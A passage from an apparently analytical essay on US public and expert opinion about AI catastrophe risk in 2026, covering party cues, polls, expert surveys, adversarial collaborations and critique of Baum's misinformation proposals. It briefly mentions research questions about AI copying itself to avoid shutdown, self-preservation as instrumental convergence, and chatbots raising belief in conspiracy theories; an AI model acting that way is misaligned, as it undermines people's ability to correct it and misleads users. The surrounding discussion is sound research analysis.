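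The donors gave this money to buy influence with politicians, not to persuade the public that the danger isn't real. The donations also did little to show voters which party was on which side, because each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans. The donors probably want allies whoever wins. Voters in South Carolina did hear a Democrat link a Republican with the AI industry, but the Democrat talked about data centres rather than the risk of catastrophe.

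### Divisions inside the parties

Some Republicans in Congress disagreed with Trump. On the day he called the danger a hoax, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said guardrails for the most advanced models made sense to him (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*, 2026). More than a dozen Republican lawmakers said that week they took the risks seriously (Raw Story, *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley continued to attack the industry on behalf of workers. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) reports that administration officials also disagreed about whether to rein in AI.

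Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes other Republicans who thought the warnings were a way for AI companies to make money. Like Marta in the earlier example of Bayes' rule, they believed the warnings less because they distrusted the companies. Hawley also distrusts the industry but wants to restrain it, so the same distrust can lead Republicans to opposite policies.

There is less evidence of a split among Democrats. Some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. The New York primary was more a contest between two groups of donors than a disagreement between the candidates over AI safety. Leading the Future's support for some Democrats shows that it considered them potential allies, but doesn't show that they shared its views.

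In September 2026, Republicans who followed politics could hear Trump, Thune and Hawley say quite different things, which in Zaller's model should reduce the division between the parties. Trump is by far the best known of the three, so his view may have mattered most.

### Comparing the signals with the polls

Only a few polls asked the same question before and after these signals:

| Repeated question | Earlier party or ideological gap | Later gap | Signals between or around the polls |
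|---|---|---|---|
| Hatz and colleagues: the government should regulate AI (local officials) | 2022: Democrats 32 points higher | 2023: Democrats 16 points higher | Few from party leaders; release of ChatGPT |
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI | 2023: Republicans about 15 points higher | June 2025: Democrats 1 point higher | Biden's order, and Trump's repeal of it |
| Annenberg: government has done too little to regulate AI | February–March 2026: Democrats 24 points higher | June–July 2026: Democrats 22 points higher | Trump's order on voluntary reviews; brief ban on two Anthropic models |
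| YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | 2023: conservatives 3 points higher | September 2026: liberals 17 points higher | All of Trump's actions on AI, and perhaps his "hoax" remarks |

In the Annenberg figures, the gap on regulation already existed at the start of spring, so Trump's remarks in September can't have created it. His earlier decisions might have, but so might people's tendency to judge the government more kindly when their own party runs it.

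Pew's figures fit the idea that Republicans became less worried after Trump embraced AI. They also fit a simpler explanation, that people worry more about a new technology while the other party is in charge. The surveys were nearly two years apart, so the change could have begun before Trump returned to office.

The YouGov figures fit poorly with the idea that conservatives copied Trump, because conservatives' concern barely changed while liberals' rose by 19 points. Liberals may have reacted against him, as Merkley and Stecula think Republicans reacted against Democrats on climate change. Trump would be an effective negative cue on AI, since 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of it in AP-NORC's September poll, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Or liberals may have found the warnings more convincing for reasons unrelated to him.

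Opinion on data centres fits this pattern even less well. Trump championed them, but Annenberg found that Republicans' opposition to having one nearby rose 15 points between spring and summer. In September he was calling the backlash a Democratic hoax while 47% of Republicans opposed data centres (Stan, 2026, *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*). That November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Such measures probably appear mostly where people are already angry, so the results don't represent the country. They do show that a president's support can fail to protect a project people don't want near their homes.

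### Finding out whether the signals caused the gap

Even if a gap opened the day after Trump's remarks, that would not prove he caused it, because he was answering warnings made only days earlier.

Voters can also influence leaders. According to Sledge, the super PACs avoided close races because they had realised how unpopular AI had become. Hawley and Thune may likewise have been responding to voters at home. If so, a politician's statement could match a poll because the politician was responding to the poll.

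A poll that shows no change can also mislead. If the effects of arguments and leaders' positions add together, as Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found, the September warnings could have raised concern among conservatives and Trump's reply could have lowered it by the same amount.

A third round of Annenberg's survey with the same people would help with some of these problems if it also asked which statements they had heard. Researchers could then see whether Republicans who knew Trump's position had changed their opinions differently from those who didn't. They would need to measure attention to politics beforehand, because people who hear more of what Trump says also hear more of other political news.

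An experiment could separate his influence from the news. Researchers could describe a proposal for compulsory inspections of AI companies to three randomly chosen groups of Republicans. One group would read only the proposal, another would also read that Trump opposes such rules, and the third would read that Thune sees a case for guardrails. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between two groups, when about half of people support the proposal, each group would need:

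2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570 people

That comes to about 4,700 Republicans, more than twice as many people as AP-NORC interviewed from all parties in September. The researchers should also ask separately how likely people think a catastrophe is, since Trump might change what Republicans want the government to do without changing how dangerous they think AI is. Toscano and Stone's experiment with invented candidates doesn't answer either question, because it measured how AI policies affect support for a candidate, not how a politician affects support for the policies.

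The main difficulty is that many Republicans already know what Trump thinks. If the group that reads only the proposal has heard him call the danger a hoax, the experiment will show little effect even if he has already changed their minds. Researchers could partly avoid this by choosing a narrower proposal on which he has taken a real but little-known position, such as the voluntary reviews in his June order.

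## Whether lessons from other disputes carry over to AI risk

Most of what researchers know about corrections, tone and party leaders comes from climate change, vaccines and other subjects, so applying it to AI risk is an argument from analogy. Persuasion depends on how people process messages, and memory, trust and loyalty work the same way whatever the subject. The audiences and media are also the same, since the Americans now hearing about AI catastrophe were arguing about vaccines a few years ago. The approaches that worked or failed in those disputes should therefore have the same results with AI risk.

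### How far the analogy goes

Broad findings about how people process messages hold up well across topics. The continued influence effect appeared in studies of both an invented warehouse fire and a real war, and the AI experiments mostly fit Coppock's finding that people's opinions shift slightly towards what they have read.

The claim is much weaker for choosing one kind of message over another. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 such choices, including whether to tell a story and whether to stress gains or losses. The more persuasive option's average advantage was typically equivalent to a correlation of only about 0.10.

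They also calculated prediction intervals, which show where the result of the next similar study will probably fall. Suppose stories beat statistics by 0.10 on average, but the true advantage varies between campaigns with a standard deviation of 0.15. The prediction interval would be:

0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.15, or about −0.19 to 0.39

Statistics would then work better than stories in about one campaign in four. O'Keefe and Hoeken found that the real intervals also included results in both directions, even after accounting for the conditions in which a message choice was supposed to work. A message format that worked in one vaccine campaign may therefore fail in the next, so campaigners have even less reason to copy it for AI without testing it.

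Disputes over AI risk have much the same audience and media coverage as earlier disputes, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that lessons from those disputes carry over. The American public divided over climate change after its leaders did, but it hardly followed them on nuclear power.

### What is different about AI

Claims about AI catastrophe are forecasts, so even people who agree on the evidence can give very different probabilities. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* explains why with a six-sided die. Suppose you know that one side has a star and two sides don't, but you can't see the other three. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, 1/6 is a reasonable answer, because you know of only one star. If they ask whether a star could come up, you might say 4/6, because four sides could have one. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from this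 kind of ignorance, not from randomness. If someone's estimate rises from 5% to 20%, they may have learned something about AI, or they may only have changed their assumptions about what they don't know.

Tobacco and oil companies mostly played down the dangers of their products, while the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have spoken publicly about the dangers of AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, quotes Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of ...". Yet both companies are still building more capable models. The distrust that made people doubt tobacco companies' reassurances could therefore make them doubt a warning about AI.

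New evidence about AI also arrives quickly. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. In September 2026, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved one in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

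Forecasters have changed their minds as the technology has advanced. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong forecasting record. Among the public, it rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. The ratings measure AI's expected importance rather than its danger, but they suggest that the record of nuclear accidents may be a better guide to opinion on AI than decades of climate polling.

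Finally, the parties' positions on AI are not yet fixed. In this respect, AI in 2026 is more like climate change in 1997 than climate change today. Findings from a time when nearly everyone knew their party's position on the climate may not yet apply to AI.

### What divides the experts

Climate campaigners can point to a near-unanimous scientific view of what causes warming, but AI experts disagree about the danger itself. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or professional experience in machine learning. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

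| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AI that does science better than the best humans | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

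Field sees two worldviews in the answers, with some experts thinking of AI as a tool that people can control and others as an agent that may develop drives of its own. But the groups overlap. Overall, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

Many of the experts did not know the terms that safety researchers use. For example, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation. Those who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. However, the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who are already worried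 also have more reason to learn the terms.

Field then randomly assigned participants one of four readings, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. None of the readings clearly changed participants' views. But only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per reading, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed took part, and just 9% of those who did were safety researchers.

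A much longer exchange of arguments had a similar result. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI. The project's funder, Open Philanthropy, helped to find the concerned group. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

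| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI outperforms human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance that AI causes severe harm of some kind within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

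The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so losing control of AI would not count as one by itself. "Severe harm" also included the loss of half the population and very low well-being.

The concerned group's estimate fell by 5 points, but the sceptics' arguments may not have caused this. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to the risk after GPT-4's release. A successful warning can therefore lower people's estimates of the danger, because they expect someone to act on the warning.

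Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years don't explain much of it either. One of the best questions for bringing the groups together was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 points to 21.5.

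The participants disagreed more about how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the record of more intelligent species, such as humans, driving others extinct. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more. The incidents of 2026 may have provided such demonstrations, but nobody has reported interviewing the same people again.

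Sceptics could think the risk was small and still care about it. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence.

In a larger tournament in 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters made predictions about AI and other threats. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that here too neither group materially changed the other's views in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. People who take part in adversarial collaborations do sometimes change their minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars who had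 tried one described a change of belief in about 34% of answers, described none in 24%, and said it was complicated in 41%.

Forecasting records haven't settled the disagreement either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that, for the progress AI went on to make on four benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% and specialists had given 24.6%. The specialists, who were more worried, were closer on those benchmarks, but across all 38 questions with known answers, the most accurate individuals were no more or less worried about the long term than the others.

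### Baum's proposals and the symmetry test

Seth Baum's *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018) was the first extended attempt to apply research on misinformation to this dispute. It uses "misinformation" for two kinds of claim. Some are plainly false, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker's statement that year that there were no projects to build artificial general intelligence, when a survey had counted 45. Others may later prove false. If one expert says people could test a superintelligent system safely and another says it would deceive its testers, at least one of them is wrong about any given system, but nobody yet knows which.

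Baum tries to stay neutral on open questions and says they need more careful analysis. But people who treat their opponents' forecasts as errors could abuse any advice on fighting misinformation. Readers can catch this with a symmetry test, which means checking whether the advice would still be acceptable if the other side used it on an open question. Both sides think their opponents are mistaken, so that belief doesn't entitle either side to a method the other can't use. The method should help people find the truth whichever side uses it.

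### Prominent people and their reputations

Baum suggests educating scholars, celebrities and journalists, who can then inform their audiences. His model is the effort to teach climate science to television weather forecasters, whose expertise is related but different. He compares them to computer scientists who work on narrow AI and face questions about superintelligence. He also thinks it may be more productive to approach people who haven't made up their minds.

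Later evidence supports that last point. At Soares's Harvard talk, people who knew little about the subject often moved towards concern, while none of the self-described experts did. Kestin and Soares also found that knowledge of the arguments had no clear relationship with people's estimates beforehand, but those who knew more gave lower estimates afterwards. One-sided briefings fail the symmetry test because a campaign group could use them to alarm journalists and an AI company could use them to reassure journalists. Inviting a well-informed opponent would make the briefings fairer.

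Baum proposes damaging the reputations of people who can't be persuaded, for instance by spreading the message that Pinker is "unenlightened about AI". He relies on a field experiment in which Nyhan and Reifler warned state legislators about fact-checkers, and says the warnings reduced false statements. But the researchers counted only bad ratings and public challenges, so the drop could mean that legislators became more careful or just that they said less.

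It is fair for people's reputations to suffer when they get checkable facts wrong, such as whether companies are trying to build a certain kind of AI, but not when they hold an unpopular view of an open question. If sceptics and worried researchers both feared ridicule, they might hide their honest estimates, which would make expert opinion harder to measure. Baum himself warns that criticism can damage useful relationships and that professional contrarians may enjoy it. Recording both sides' forecasts and scoring them later would be a fairer way to hold people to account.

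Baum also wants the public to reward companies for accurate messages about superintelligence. He compares this to greenwashing, in which a polluter exaggerates its virtue but at least tells people that the environment matters. However, even an accurate message can lose credibility when it comes from a company, as it did with the Republicans who dismissed company leaders' warnings as a way to make money.

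### Open questions and expert consensus

Journalists like to report two sides of a story, which for years helped make settled climate science look doubtful. Baum proposes giving them real disagreements to cover instead, such as how governments should regulate AI or what values it should have.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published by Asterisk, has some authors who expect AI to transform the world within a decade and others who expect gradual change, as with electricity. At a 2025 workshop, some of them looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. They agreed that nobody has solved the problem of making AI reliably follow human values, that AI should not control critical systems, and that companies should accept independent audits. They disagree much more deeply about the long term. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal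 Technology* calls this disagreement "paradigmatic", because its writers expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years.

Opponents can also be wrong together. Both groups expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, but OpenAI's agents solved the Millennium Prize problem less than a year later. The advice to focus on open questions passes the symmetry test only if neither side decides alone which questions are closed. A campaigner removes the main disagreement from the debate by telling journalists to cover regulation on the grounds that the danger is settled. A sceptic does the same by telling them to cover bias on the grounds that extinction is science fiction.

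Baum saw little expert consensus on superintelligence in 2018, so he wanted researchers to build a consensus through ordinary scholarship and then publicise it. People learn what climate scientists think when they are told about the scientific consensus, but the adversarial collaboration suggests that more discussion won't necessarily produce a consensus on AI.

Some advocates already claim that there is a consensus on AI risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* asserts a "broad consensus" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat which people should address. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Kestin and Soares cite a different question, about extinction or disempowerment, from a 2023 survey of AI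 researchers. The median answer was 5% and the average was 16.2%, so a minority with very high estimates must have raised the average. A campaigner who quoted only the average, or a sceptic who quoted only the median, would mislead people about how widely the answers varied.

Reporting the range of expert opinion passes the symmetry test. It may persuade fewer people than claiming a consensus would. AI Impacts found that even citing experts' worry did little to raise estimates of the risk.

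### Affirming an audience's values

People may resist the idea of superintelligence because it threatens their sense of worth or their belief that humans are in control. Baum therefore recommends affirming what an audience cares about before challenging its views. For example, a speaker could tell AI researchers that their work is valuable and then explain why it might be dangerous. He also gives the example of telling people who worry about catastrophe that they are right to care about it and then explaining why AI may not be such a large risk.

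Either side could honestly use this advice, so it passes the symmetry test. Its effects are less certain. Kalla and Broockman's non-judgemental conversations had small but lasting effects. In the trial by Reavis and colleagues, however, asking parents to affirm their own values did not make them more willing to vaccinate their children.

Baum goes further and suggests using research funding and places at conferences to make belief in superintelligence more attractive to computer scientists. He says this assumes the belief is correct, but the test rules out that assumption. If AI companies funded researchers for doubting the danger, people would rightly compare them to the tobacco industry. Funding good research regardless of its conclusions would avoid this problem.

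He also advised keeping AI out of party politics and praised two early bills with sponsors from both parties. The climate record supports this advice, and both sides could follow it without harming the debate. But Trump's "hoax" remarks show that campaigners can't always control whether an issue becomes partisan.

### Refutations and bare denials

Baum cites a meta-analysis that found detailed refutations were the best way to correct misconceptions in science classes. He expected them to suit experts and students better than the general public, who may only hear a sound bite. The later chatbot experiments suggest he was too pessimistic about the public, because detailed answers to people's own reasons for believing conspiracy theories reduced their belief for months.

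Conversations with an AI can reduce people's belief in misinformation, but the benefit may not extend to new claims. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) found that these conversations don't leave people better at spotting falsehoods by themselves.

Detailed refutation does fairly well on the symmetry test because it gives people reasons they can check. But a chatbot was about as effective at raising belief in conspiracy theories as at lowering it, so detail can also help a false claim. Someone refuting a forecast fairly would name their sources, admit what remains uncertain, and let the other side reply.

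Baum advised against messages of the form "X is false" because he feared that people would remember X and forget that it was false. Later research has largely overturned this concern by finding that backfire effects are rare and that repeating a claim once can make a correction clearer. *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2022) reports eight experiments from the last two months of the 2020 American election. Fact-checks reliably made people's beliefs more accurate, though the effect faded and attitudes hardly changed.

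When a claim is plainly false, a bare denial is therefore better than silence, and an explanation is better still. But on an open question, "X is false" is a bad message because nobody knows it to be true. A sceptic can instead say that the evidence for catastrophe is weak, and a worried researcher can say that the evidence for safety is weak, without pretending the question is settled.

### Inoculation against a view that may be true

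Baum's proposal to inoculate people against misinformation is the hardest to judge. A good warning protects people from a false claim, but if the claim is true, the warning makes them resist it before they hear the case for it.

*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a 2010 meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains, who found that inoculation also protects people against arguments the inoculation didn't cover. This is useful against vaccine myths, but it could be a problem in disputes over AI risk. Someone inoculated against a poor argument for AI catastrophe might later resist a good one, and someone warned about a careless sceptic might dismiss a careful one.

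Researchers need to test whether a warning makes people better at judging arguments or only less willing to believe them. Suppose people accept 60% of one side's sound arguments and 40% of its unsound ones. After a general warning to distrust that side, they might accept 40% and 20%. They reject more unsound arguments, but the difference is still 20 points, so they are no better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. A warning about one specific error might instead leave them accepting 58% of the sound arguments and 25% of the unsound ones, a difference of 33 points.

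Many tests of warnings about misinformation can't distinguish better judgement from a general drop in belief. In one part of *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), 100 simulated people rated 2,000 false claims written by AI. The fullest warning made the most convincing set of claims 0.58 points less believable. But as the paper notes, a test with only false claims can't show whether judgement improved, and real people may respond differently from simulated ones.

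Baum also suggests explaining why people spread a false claim, for example that Pinker dismisses superintelligence because it threatens his story of progress. This part of the advice fails the symmetry test, because a sceptic can just as easily say that researchers warn of catastrophe to win funding. A person with a bad motive can also be right. Such accusations can still make an argument less persuasive, as DiGiuseppe and Robison found with chatbots.

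Such warnings could also divide people further. *When Truth Misleads* (2026) argues that people who distrust an institution may dismiss its inoculation or even react against it. A warning from an AI safety group might then mostly protect people who already agree with the group, and each side's supporters might become harder to persuade.

If high stakes were enough to justify inoculating people, both sides could use the method. Someone who fears extinction might argue that wrongly ignoring the danger would be far worse than wrongly believing in it. But Baum notes that a well-designed superintelligence might prevent other catastrophes, so a false belief that stops people from building one could also be disastrous.

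Inoculation is easier to defend when it only warns people about a particular error and leaves the larger question open. For example, a worried researcher could explain in advance that AI can do things nobody programmed it to do, and a sceptic could explain that an expert's 10% estimate is a judgement, not a measurement. Each could also ask an opponent to check the wording first. The participants in the adversarial collaboration could describe each other's arguments well, so it is reasonable to expect the same of campaigners.
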